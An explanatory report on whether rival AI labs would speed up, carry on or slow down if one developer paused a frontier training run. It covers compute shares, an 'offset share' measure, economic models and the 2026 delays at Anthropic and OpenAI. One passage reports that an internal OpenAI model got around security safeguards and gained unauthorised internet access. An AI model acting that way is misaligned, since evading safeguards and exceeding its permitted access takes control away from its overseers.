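# How competing AI developers would respond if a rival paused or delayed a frontier training run

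## What a pause stops, and what rivals can do about it

A handful of companies build the most capable AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). A new generation of models usually begins with a frontier training run, which is meant to produce a model more capable than any existing one. A developer, or lab, pauses when it stops such a run or postpones its start although it could have gone ahead. If it only postpones the start, "delay" is the more exact word. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training on safety grounds and acknowledged that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). The effect of a pause depends largely on how competitors respond. If they speed up, the most advanced AI may arrive at about the same time from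 a different company, but it may arrive later if they carry on as planned or slow down too.

### How a lab divides its compute

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that this stage can last months and takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the lab rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining gives a model its raw ability to compress the information in text, and that RL teaches it to solve science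 problems, write code and behave as a helpful and honest assistant.

An RL run needs a pretrained model to start from, so a lab that postpones pretraining also delays everything it would have built on the new model. It can still run more RL on its existing models and sell the results. A lab that pauses RL has to put off further work on its newest pretrained model, but it can go on pretraining the next one.

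Most research compute goes to neither kind of final run. Labs use it for smaller experiments, synthetic data generation, and models they never release. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development (R&D) compute spending went to the runs that produced released models. The share was 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. It was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that had disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of money, with wide error bars. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the computation is probably higher.

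Serving customers takes another large part of a lab's compute. The most detailed figures so far are in Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public. According to Tom's Hardware's analysis of the filing, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company's compute bill was $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. At most 27% of that went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and internal use of its models. OpenAI's split was more even in 2025, with roughly half for R&D and half for customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

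Safety work is a small item by comparison, at about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company classed work as capability work when it served safety and capability equally, so the figure is on the low side. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic wrote that it expects such numbers would change if labs coordinated to slow down.

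These shares suggest that a single frontier run uses a modest part of a lab's compute over a year. If a lab gives two thirds of its compute to R&D, and a tenth of that to final runs, then all its final runs in a year use between 6% and 7% of the total. This is only a rough guide, because it combines one company's ratio from 2024 with another's from 2026, and a run uses a much bigger share of the chips while it is under way. But it explains why a lab can look busy from the outside during a pause, since its experiments continue, its products stay on sale and its staff have plenty to do. Today's fleets are also large relative to past frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents (compute measured in units of one common Nvidia chip) could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. OpenAI had about 1.7 million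 at the end of 2025.

Chips freed by a pause seldom sit idle, since several of Anthropic's largest contracts require it to pay a minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes an illustrative lab that spends 66% of its compute on making models more capable. When the lab slows down, that share falls to 20% and the share for serving customers rises to 51%. Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety when it paused frontier training in August 2026. A lab could also move the freed chips to experiments for its next model, in which case the pause would hold it back much less than its announcement suggests.

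### The responses open to a rival

A competitor that learns of a pause can try to exploit it by getting more compute. New data centres can cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build, so planning them does little for a lab that wants to exploit a gap of a few weeks. Anthropic, for example, plans to set up its own as part of compute spending of up to $567 billion, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Renting is quicker if another company, possibly a competitor, has chips to spare. In 2026 Anthropic leased all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with over 220,000 chips, mainly because it was short of compute to serve its own customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. In principle, labs could bid for much more, since Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, OpenAI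 and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, though other companies had their own uses for much of the rest.

A rival can also raise its research share, the fraction of its compute that it spends on building more capable models, by moving compute from serving customers to training. Anthropic, at least, may face no technical obstacle to this, since its S-1 describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". The obstacle is lost revenue. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in revenue on $2.4 billion of serving costs, and demand exceeded what it could supply. At that average ratio, each dollar of compute moved away from customers would have cost it nearly seven dollars of revenue.

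A rival can also change its timing. It can start a planned run earlier, if the chips and data are ready, or cut training and testing short to release a model sooner. Labs do the latter under commercial pressure. Epoch AI argues that OpenAI used less compute in the final training of GPT-5 than in that of GPT-4.5 because scaling up further would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under market pressure to release the model soon.

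A rival may also approach researchers who joined the pausing lab to work on the largest models and now have to wait, or business clients who were counting on the next release. But a pause might instead draw staff towards the lab that makes it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many of Anthropic's hires joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, though he has an interest in saying so and gives no numbers.

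Finally, a rival can carry on as before, perhaps because it is already training as fast as its chips allow, or it can pause too. It might pause because it shares the worry that prompted the first pause, or because it has less reason to hurry when a competitor slows down.

### The offset share

These responses need a common measure. The offset share is the extra training compute that rivals use because of a pause, divided by the training compute that the pausing lab withheld. Suppose that a lab withholds 100 units during a pause and its rivals respond by using 40 units more than they otherwise would have. The offset share is 0.4, and total training compute falls by 60. In general:

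change in total training compute = −(1 − offset share) × compute withheld

At an offset share of 1, rivals replace all the training that the pause removed, and the total doesn't change. At 0, they carry on as planned, and the total falls by the full 100. If the share is negative, rivals slow down too, so at −0.3 the total falls by 130. If it is above 1, they add more training than the pause removed, so at 1.3 the total is 30 higher than if nobody had paused.

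The main difficulty in estimating the offset share is working out how much of a rival's extra training happened because of the pause. Rivals' compute grows whether or not anyone pauses. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, and at that rate a lab's compute grows by about 17% in six weeks. An observer who attributed all of a rival's increase during a six-week pause to the pause would find a large offset where there might be none. The increase should instead be compared with what the rival would have done anyway, which nobody outside the company observes directly. The offset share also depends on the period measured. A lab that delays a run uses the compute later, so the amount it withheld shrinks towards zero over a long enough period. The offset share is therefore most useful when measured over the pause itself.

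The offset share also leaves out some forms of racing. A rival that hires away good researchers may progress faster without using more compute. One that rushes out a half-finished model may use less training compute than it had planned, so its offset share would be negative even though it is competing harder. Some labs also make more progress than others with the same compute. An offset share of 1 therefore does not guarantee that the most advanced AI arrives on the original date.

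Economists call choices strategic substitutes when one competitor doing less gives the others an incentive to do more. If one of two bakeries on a street bakes fewer loaves, the other gains by baking more for the customers left without bread. Choices are strategic complements when one competitor doing less gives the others an incentive to do less too. If one of two filling stations on a road reduces its discount, the other can keep its drivers with a smaller discount, so it gains by reducing its own.

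If training effort is a strategic substitute, a pause gives rivals a reason to train more, which pushes the offset share above 0. If it is a strategic complement, a pause gives them a reason to train less, which pushes the share towards negative values. But rivals may be unable to act on these incentives. A lab that is already using all its chips and can't rent more will have an offset share near 0, even if it wants to train more.

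### Being overtaken and being outrun

A change of front-runner does not necessarily mean that a rival responded, though people often treat it as proof. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by the date when developers build AI that exceeds a chosen level of capability. A simple invented example with two labs shows how that date can move.

In this example, lab A would reach some capability in month 6 and lab B in month 8, so A's lead is two months. That lead is realistic. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei, when he announced a delay of at least six weeks at Anthropic, said leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The shorter of the two delays below is based on those six weeks, which is about 1.4 months.

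| A's delay (months) | What B does | A arrives in month | B arrives in month | The frontier slips by (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | carries on | 7.4 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1.4 | speeds up by 0.5 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 1.4 |
| 3 | carries on | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 | speeds up by 0.5 | 9 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | slows down by 0.5 | 9 | 8.5 | 2.5 |

With the short delay, A still arrives first, and the frontier slips by the full 1.4 months. B would have to speed up by more than 0.6 months to arrive before A, so speeding up by half a month does not change the date. With the three-month delay, B arrives first even if it does nothing, and the frontier slips by only two months. If B also speeds up by half a month, the frontier slips by 1.5 months. In that case, half of A's three-month delay does not delay the frontier. One month is lost because B was close behind, and only the remaining half month because B responded.

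A's delay usually holds back the frontier by the length of that delay or by A's lead over B minus B's speed-up, whichever is smaller. A long pause by a lab with a short lead will therefore look futile even if every competitor ignores it. If there are several rivals, B is the one that would reach the frontier soonest.

The example assumes that B's progress doesn't depend on A's, which is doubtful. Denain and Wu point out that lagging companies can use the leader's publications, train on the output of its models, or just learn that something is possible. They expected such companies to need fewer experiments and so to spend a larger share of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, so the evidence is thin. Amodei also accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". To the extent that this is true, a pause by the leader would slow its followers even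 if they didn't choose to slow down, and B would arrive somewhat after month 8.

How rivals would respond to a pause remains in dispute. They may speed up to fill the gap, because a competitor's pause makes each month of extra speed more valuable to them. They may carry on at the same pace, because they already train about as fast as their chips, staff and budgets allow. Or they may slow down too, because a pause eases the pressure on them or sets a standard they have reason to match.

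## The case that rivals would fill the gap

Several people with influence over frontier AI have argued that a pause by one lab would achieve little. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company in June 2026, supports building the means for a coordinated slowdown. Favaro and Clark think a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider deliberation they see as missing. Commentators in Lawfare quoted that passage and agreed that such a pause would accomplish little, although they thought stopping might be the responsible course for frontier developers as a group.

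Jared Kaplan had made a similar argument in a TIME magazine interview in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities ran too far ahead of its safety work. He said that restraint by one company "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs kept advancing (quoted in Qi, 2026, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*), and that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

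US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent applied the argument to countries. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. He was speaking at a Breitbart News event in Washington on 8 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race*. Both outlets also report him saying that nothing else would matter if China got ahead.

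None of these statements predicts that rivals would speed up. Anthropic worries that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead", but a rival could do that without speeding up. Kaplan described competitors who were already moving fast, and Bessent described Chinese developers who would not stop. A rival that carried on as planned would fit all three descriptions, and its offset share would be 0.

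Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A lab in that position races whether or not its rival stops. The game therefore explains why labs are reluctant to pause alone, but it gives a rival no reason to train more when one of them does.

Anthropic's argument still has force if rivals do no extra training in response to a pause (an offset share of 0), because it is not only about the total amount of training. Anthropic warns in its essay that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown lets the least cautious developers catch up. If a careful lab pauses while a careless one continues, the careless lab may be the first to reach a dangerous capability.

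### How a pause could speed rivals up

Rivals would fill the gap in the stronger sense only if the pause gave them something they lacked. The most obvious candidate is revenue. After some months, a lab that postpones its next model will be selling an older model than its competitors. Some of its customers will then switch, and their spending can help pay for a rival's chips.

According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, its compute for training, research and internal use cost at least 36 cents for every dollar of revenue. If a rival spent new revenue in the same proportion, gaining customers worth $1 billion a year would pay for about $360 million of such compute a year. Serving those customers would take about another $150 million of compute a year at Anthropic's average cost. A rival that couldn't get more chips quickly would have to serve them with chips it already had,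 and might take some from research. Its training could then slow down at first, and speed up only after it had used the new revenue to add capacity.

Switching costs also affect the timing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists them among the advantages of being first, together with early access to hardware, data and research talent when these are scarce. During a pause, switching costs protect the pausing lab for a while because its customers find it inconvenient to leave, but they also make it harder to win back customers who have left.

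Staff could move to a rival faster than customers could. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, an online forum post, predicts that rivals would accelerate. A sudden pause would leave the people who train frontier models with little to do, or in jobs they didn't choose. They often have high status and long-standing connections inside the company, so they can take others with them. Their inside knowledge and rare skills would probably speed up a competitor that was still training. As an example of their bargaining power, the post cites the revolt at OpenAI, where employees threatened to join a competitor en masse after the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. A lab that expected such losses would have a strong reason never to pause.

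The post opens with a disclaimer that its author knows almost nothing about how these companies govern themselves. It assumes they have no plan for a pause and suggests remedies such as early warning, other projects and paid leave. One reader added that labs should pay staff mainly in money that keeps its value during a pause and less in shares of future profit. Another pointed out that software companies often move people between very different teams.

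Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it would delay its next pretraining run. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including senior technical team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The reassignments gave these employees work to do, but it is too early to know how many will stay.

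Some staff would also rather work at a lab that slows down. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September because he thought it was racing OpenAI towards systems that would be difficult or impossible to control. One resignation and a petition can't show what most of a training team would do, but they do show that a lab can lose staff by not slowing down.

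Investors could also help rivals fill the gap. Labs raise money on the strength of models they have not built yet. If a pause makes one lab's future look worse, investors may put their money into its competitors, which can then buy more compute. Anthropic's delay offers an early test because the company had recently listed its shares. Citing the *Financial Times*, HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the shares were up 8%, at $99, around the time of the announcement. This is only weak evidence against an exodus of investors, since many things move a newly listed share in a day.

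Finally, a rival may expect to sell its next model to more people. The cost of training a model does not depend on how many customers it will have, so a larger market can justify a larger run. Suppose a run costs $2 billion and the better model would earn an extra $30 from each customer over its lifetime. With 60 million customers, it would bring in $1.8 billion, and the lab would not go ahead. If 10 million more switched from a competitor, it would bring in $2.1 billion, and the run would be profitable. But the lab would have to believe it could keep most of those new customers until the model had earned back its cost, and a pause of a few weeks gives it little reason to believe that.

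### What the textbook model predicts

Economists have a standard model, called Cournot competition, for working out how much competitors replace when one firm sells less. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking the others' sales as given, and the price depends on the total amount sold.

Suppose there are N equal firms, and the price is a − bQ, where Q is total sales. Each unit costs c to supply. A firm that sells q units makes a profit of (a − bQ − c)q, and it does best where

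a − c − bQ − bq = 0

Now let one firm hold back and sell only x units, while the other N − 1 firms each sell whatever suits them best. Total sales are x + (N − 1)q. Putting this into the condition above gives

q = (a − c − bx) / (bN)

For every unit the first firm withdraws, each of its N − 1 rivals sells 1/N of a unit more. Together the rivals replace (N − 1)/N of the withdrawn output, which is half with two firms, two thirds with three and four fifths with five.

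For example, suppose there are three firms, b is 1 and a − c is 400. Each firm sells 100 units. If one firm cuts its sales by 30, the other two each raise theirs by 10, so total sales fall by 10. The two firms stop there because every extra unit lowers the price of everything else they sell.

Constant unit cost is a generous assumption for AI companies that are short of chips. Suppose instead that each extra unit costs a firm more than the last, with marginal cost c + kbq, which rises k times as steeply as the price falls. The same steps then give a replacement share of (N − 1)/(N + k).

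| Number of firms | Constant cost (k = 0) | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 33% | 15% |
| 4 | 75% | 60% | 43% | 21% |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 50% | 27% |

Rivals never replace all of the lost output, even with constant costs, although they come close when there are very many of them. With three firms and a k of 3, where k reflects how steeply marginal cost rises with output, they replace a third. Nobody has measured k for AI services, but it must be high for a company that is already turning customers away for lack of chips.

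These percentages describe sales of AI services, and a lab that pauses training does not stop selling. It may even sell more if it uses the freed chips to serve customers, as the lab in Dean and Larsen's example does. In the Cournot model, a firm that sells more causes its rivals to sell less, so a pause could at first reduce rivals' revenue. The textbook result supports the view only later, once the pausing lab has begun to lose customers because it has no new model. Even then, the result predicts only how much more rivals would sell, and they could spend the proceeds on something other than training.

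### How a race differs from a market

Developers undertake training runs partly to reach a new capability before anyone else, and the reward may depend more on the order in which they reach it than on how much they sell. Two recent models help show how this matters, but their results differ.

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, set out to study whether the growth of AI encourages investment in renewable energy, but their model also bears on pauses. A developer chooses how capable to make its AI, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best that current methods allow. More capability earns more money and uses more energy. In simplified notation, with a single energy price, the developer's profit from capability x is

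V·x^m − C·x^n

V is what customers would pay for a model at the frontier, and C is the cost of the energy it would need. The exponents m and n describe how quickly value and energy use rise with capability. If value rises at least as fast as energy use, the developer goes all the way to the frontier or doesn't build at all. If energy use rises faster, it stops where the next improvement would cost more than it earned:

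x = (mV / nC)^(1/(n − m)), up to a maximum of 1

Gui and Dai argue that competition reduces profit margins, which makes developers more sensitive to the cost of energy. Sharing a market therefore lowers each developer's return to scaling. A competitor's withdrawal would then raise the return for those who remain, giving them a reason to build a more capable model.

The effect could be large. Let m be 1 and n be 2, and suppose that a competitor's presence had reduced V by a quarter, a figure assumed here for illustration and not taken from the paper. When the competitor withdraws, V rises by a third, and so does the capability the remaining developer prefers. Compute use rises with the square of capability in this example, so it increases by 78%.

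But this applies only to a market of moderate size. Gui and Dai find that when demand is strong enough, margins stay high despite competition and both developers scale to the frontier. A competitor's withdrawal would then not change what the remaining developer builds, because it is already building the most capable system it can. Gui and Dai think the value of capability may be growing at least as fast as its energy requirements near today's frontier, which would make this the more relevant case for leading labs. The model also covers only a single period, so it is better suited to a competitor that leaves the market than to one that pauses for six weeks.

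In a preprint marked as preliminary and incomplete, Qi instead models the timing of a release. Two firms each develop a model that improves with time, quickly at first and then more slowly. The firm that releases first takes more than half of the market, because developers build their software around its model and users find it costly to switch. Each firm would like to wait and release a better model but fears that the other will release first, so both release early.

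The fear of being second can make firms release much earlier. Suppose that the gap between a model's quality and its ceiling closes at a continuous rate of 1 per year, that money loses 10% of its value per year of waiting, and that the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. Under Qi's equations, a firm without a competitor would release after 2.4 years, and two competing firms would both release after about 0.7 years. If one paused for a long time, the other would have no reason to rush and could keep improving its model. If the pause were short, the other would still want to release before its competitor came back, but could wait until shortly before then.

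So in this model, a pause makes the rival release later, which is the opposite of filling the gap. But the model assumes that development speed is fixed and that firms choose only when to release. A rival that could also speed up development might use the pause to build a lead that the pausing lab could not close. In other economic models of contests, competitors choose how much effort to make, and a rival's response depends partly on how close the competitors are.

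How much a developer gains by being first is also uncertain. Askell and colleagues note that later entrants can use the leader's research and learn from how the market responds to it, and that some scholars think these advantages often outweigh those of being first. If that is true of AI, rivals have less to gain by hurrying during a competitor's pause.

### Spare speed and short pauses

A rival can accelerate only if it is not already moving as fast as it can. People who expect rivals to fill the gap could reply that labs can redirect their compute quickly. Qi recounts that in December 2025, after Google's Gemini model overtook ChatGPT on important benchmarks, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside OpenAI, and the company moved resources from planned products to compete.

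That episode is good evidence that a leading lab can step up its efforts at short notice. But OpenAI did so because a competitor had moved ahead. If labs push hardest when they are falling behind, a competitor's pause removes one reason to push, and they might not speed up even though they could.

The other weak point is the assumption that a short pause would make customers switch to rivals. Anthropic's delay postponed the start of pretraining from November 2026 to January 2027, and the resulting model would have reached customers only some time after that. In the meantime the company had two new models to sell, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it announced on 9 November, as Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports. The delay therefore gave businesses that were happy with Claude no obvious reason to leave.

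Besides delaying a training run, Anthropic held back the general release of some advanced models because they did not meet its standards, and customers notice a missing product sooner than a delayed run. The delay could also grow. Amodei, who considered even six weeks substantial, said the company would extend it if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory in January. A large customer choosing a supplier for several years might care more about who will be ahead next year than about who is ahead now. If so, customers could start to leave before the pausing lab's products had fallen behind, though so far there is no evidence that any have.

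Bessent's version of the argument depends instead on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Amodei puts them generally six to 12 months behind, according to Mathur. A six-week delay would use up 12% to 23% of that lead, so Chinese developers working at their present speed would still be behind when it ended. They could take the lead only if they sped up a great deal or if all the leading American labs paused for much longer. Bessent was rejecting a national pause, and his argument is much stronger against a long one than against a delay of a few weeks at one company.

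Chinese progress may also depend in part on American progress. The Straits Times reports that on the day Bessent spoke, US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) from American models. If the accusation is correct and the material helps the companies train their own models, an American pause would probably slow them somewhat too.

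Bessent's claim that China would keep going if the United States stopped is a prediction. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, replied to him that nobody knows how Beijing would respond to a proposal to pace AI development, and that it would be foolish not to find out. By November, Bessent was describing a dialogue in which the two governments would compare methods for testing advanced models and discuss serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow down, so it does not yet test his prediction.

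## The case that rivals would carry on or slow down

When one lab pauses, a rival may keep to its plans because it can't go any faster, or it may choose to slow down. Either response would contradict the prediction that rivals speed up to offset the pause, but the arguments for the two responses differ and partly conflict. The offset share would be 0 if the rival kept to its plans and negative if it slowed down.

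### Rivals at full speed

Anthropic's case against pausing alone assumes only that rivals would carry on. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, adds that responsible developers who paused would lose their ability to do safety research.

The best reason to think rivals wouldn't speed up is that the leading labs are already racing. A lab that fears being overtaken has presumably rented all the chips it can afford and is using as many of them for training as it can without making its service too poor for customers. A competitor's pause may strengthen the lab's motive to speed up without providing more chips.

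A shortage of chips stops rivals from using more compute to exploit a competitor's pause, but it also makes them less likely to ease off when the change in pressure is small. Suppose a lab wants to use 130 units of compute a month for training but has only 100. If a competitor's pause makes speed more valuable, the lab might want 150 units, and if the pause makes the lab feel safer, it might want only 115. In both cases it still uses 100. It slows down only if the amount it wants falls below 100.

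The limit is less strict than this example suggests, because a lab can divert chips from serving customers. That would be expensive for a lab with Anthropic's ratio of revenue to serving costs, so a rival would have to expect a large gain from a few weeks of extra speed.

How much rivals gain from a pause depends on how far it sets back the lab that pauses. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because its other research continues. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. He expects a longer delay from another measure Anthropic announced the same day, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. He projects that if this practice continued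 as AI took over more AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

These are medians from a forecasting model with very uncertain inputs. But a rival whose own forecasters reached similar numbers would see little to gain from exploiting the pretraining delay.

### Less reason to hurry

Rivals would choose to slow down if they are hurrying partly out of fear of each other. In a comment on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley describes a lab that wants to build AI safely before someone else builds it unsafely. He argues that the best speed for such a lab is neither too fast nor slower than everyone else, so it could slow down if everyone else did.

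Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The statement refers to several developers, so a pause by one of them would not be enough to test it.

RogerDearnaley also gives rough numbers for why Anthropic does not stop alone. If there is about an 80% chance of things going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% when another lab does, then stopping alone is a bad bet. This assumes that the others keep racing. Suppose instead that a pause has a probability p of bringing them along, and that a joint slowdown would raise the chance of success to 90%, a figure assumed here for illustration. The chance of success after a pause is then

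0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p

This is higher than 80% only if p is above two thirds. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, p still has to be above 57%. A lab with these beliefs should therefore pause first only if it thinks its rivals will probably follow.

Felstead points out that each lab may think itself more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Such a lab would be glad to see a competitor stop, and could then take more time itself. But it would still have to watch the labs that had not stopped, so in a crowded field one pause relieves little of the pressure. For example, if three labs expect to reach some capability in months 6, 8 and 8.5, and the leader pauses for a long time, the second lab is still only half a month ahead of the third.

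### What a costly pause tells others

A pause can also change what rivals believe about the danger. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Felstead notes that it attracted tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused. Signing a letter requires almost no sacrifice, but a lab that stops its own training gives up something valuable, so its competitors may infer that it has found a serious problem.

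How much they should infer depends on how likely the lab was to pause anyway. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the next generation of models is too dangerous to train yet. It believes that a competitor would pause with a probability of 60% if this were true and 10% if it were false. After seeing a pause, it should raise its estimate to

(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%

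If pausing has so little downside that the competitor would have a 40% chance of pausing even without the danger, the estimate rises only to 27%.

Anthropic's delay in November resembles a pause that sacrifices little. Amodei wrote that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted it, so rivals learned about Anthropic's standards but very little about any new danger. Investors did not treat the delay as a sacrifice, since the company's shares closed up 15.9% that day, according to WPXI. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would risk exposure by a whistleblower and throw away the company's reputation for very little.

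OpenAI's delay in September followed an incident in which an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Rivals can learn more from a delay prompted by a specific incident, but they might still attribute this one to weak security at OpenAI and see no reason to stop their own training.

Some supporters of a unilateral pause expect its political effects to matter more than the lost training. In online debates during 2026, one supporter imagined Anthropic stopping all capability work for three months, moving all its resources to safety, letting outsiders verify this and asking the other labs to join. He thought this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind and show politicians that the race was a real threat. Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs might not follow, but he doubted they could catch up much in three months. He cited as a precedent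 the stir among governments when Anthropic chose not to release its Mythos model to the public immediately.

Another supporter wrote a fictional news story about such a pause. Within two days, five governments call for emergency negotiations and a bill to halt data centre construction gains eight new sponsors in Congress. In the story, Anthropic gives almost no evidence for its decision, and critics thought governments would find an unexplained pause irrational and might ignore it. One critic doubted that the Chinese government took the risk of extinction seriously and suspected it mainly wanted an end to American export controls on chips. He also thought Anthropic's safety research could collapse for lack of money while OpenAI and Google DeepMind carried on. The writer conceded that the story's joint statement came implausibly fast. He put the chance of adequate laws at under 50%, even if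 governments made serious efforts to legislate.

The critics thought a pause might work. One described a version he found more believable, in which the lab first tries every repair it can think of. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the British government's AI Security Institute then check the evidence that the repairs have failed. The lab presents that evidence to its competitors before asking lawmakers to stop everyone. Competitors and lawmakers would be persuaded mainly by the evidence, and the pause would show that the lab believes it.

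OpenAI's response to Anthropic's announcement was friendly. Lotz reports that on the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay proposing shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. But Lotz mentions no matching delay by OpenAI, and since the essay appeared within hours, they may have started it before the announcement. The essay is evidence that the two companies share a worry, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic's pause changed OpenAI's plans.

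### Pressure from staff and customers

Employees, recruits and customers can ask the remaining labs why they continue. Amodei calls a version of this pressure the "Race to the Top". When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. He says he has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

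Leading by example may work less well for a pause than for most safety practices, because a company that copies a pause gives up training time, while one that copies a testing procedure can still train its next model. Amodei also says that a leading company has more influence over others, so a lab that lost its lead by pausing would lose some of that influence. He calls a general pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which makes it harder to cite him when asking another lab to stop.

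The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic encourages rivals to copy its safety practices, but thinks that by trying to stay in front it also encourages them to hurry towards superintelligence. Since Amodei grants that a company in second place can still set an example, thezvi sees less need for Anthropic to lead. On that view, a pause could do some good even if nobody copied it, because rivals would no longer have Anthropic to chase.

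Staff pressure already exists at more than one company. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said some of its senior leaders and many employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition. But the petition is addressed to the US government and does not ask the signatories' own employers to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that the labs' temporary slowdowns were a good first step, but that he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

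### Followers with less to copy

Some rivals might slow down without choosing to. The AI Futures Project expects that Chinese labs would do so if the United States slowed its own labs, because the American models they could distil (train on the outputs of) would be less capable, and the models and algorithms they could steal would be weaker.

The group estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. At their present speed, Chinese labs would close that gap in four to eight months, so taking a year would mean slowing to between one third and two thirds of that speed. That would be a large reduction, although both estimates are the group's own judgements.

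The estimate also assumes that the government restrains every American lab. If only Anthropic paused, Chinese labs could keep distilling models from OpenAI and Google, and the effect would be much smaller. A single lab's pause would have the greatest effect if that lab were well ahead, since no other lab would have an equally good model for Chinese labs to copy.

American labs may be reducing this dependence. RogerDearnaley's impression is that Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation much harder and that Chinese labs have begun to fall behind as a result. If so, a pause would now slow Chinese labs less, because they are copying less, but they would have further to go to catch up.

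The offset share can miss this kind of slowdown. A lab that can no longer copy a better model may have to use more compute to reach the same capability. Its offset share would then be positive even though its progress had slowed.

The AI Futures Project also argues that a lab could end up with a larger effective lead if it slowed down and improved its security. American companies' security cannot yet withstand a determined foreign government, so if a lab raced to superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards. Anthropic said that one of the two main reasons for its delay was to better protect its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

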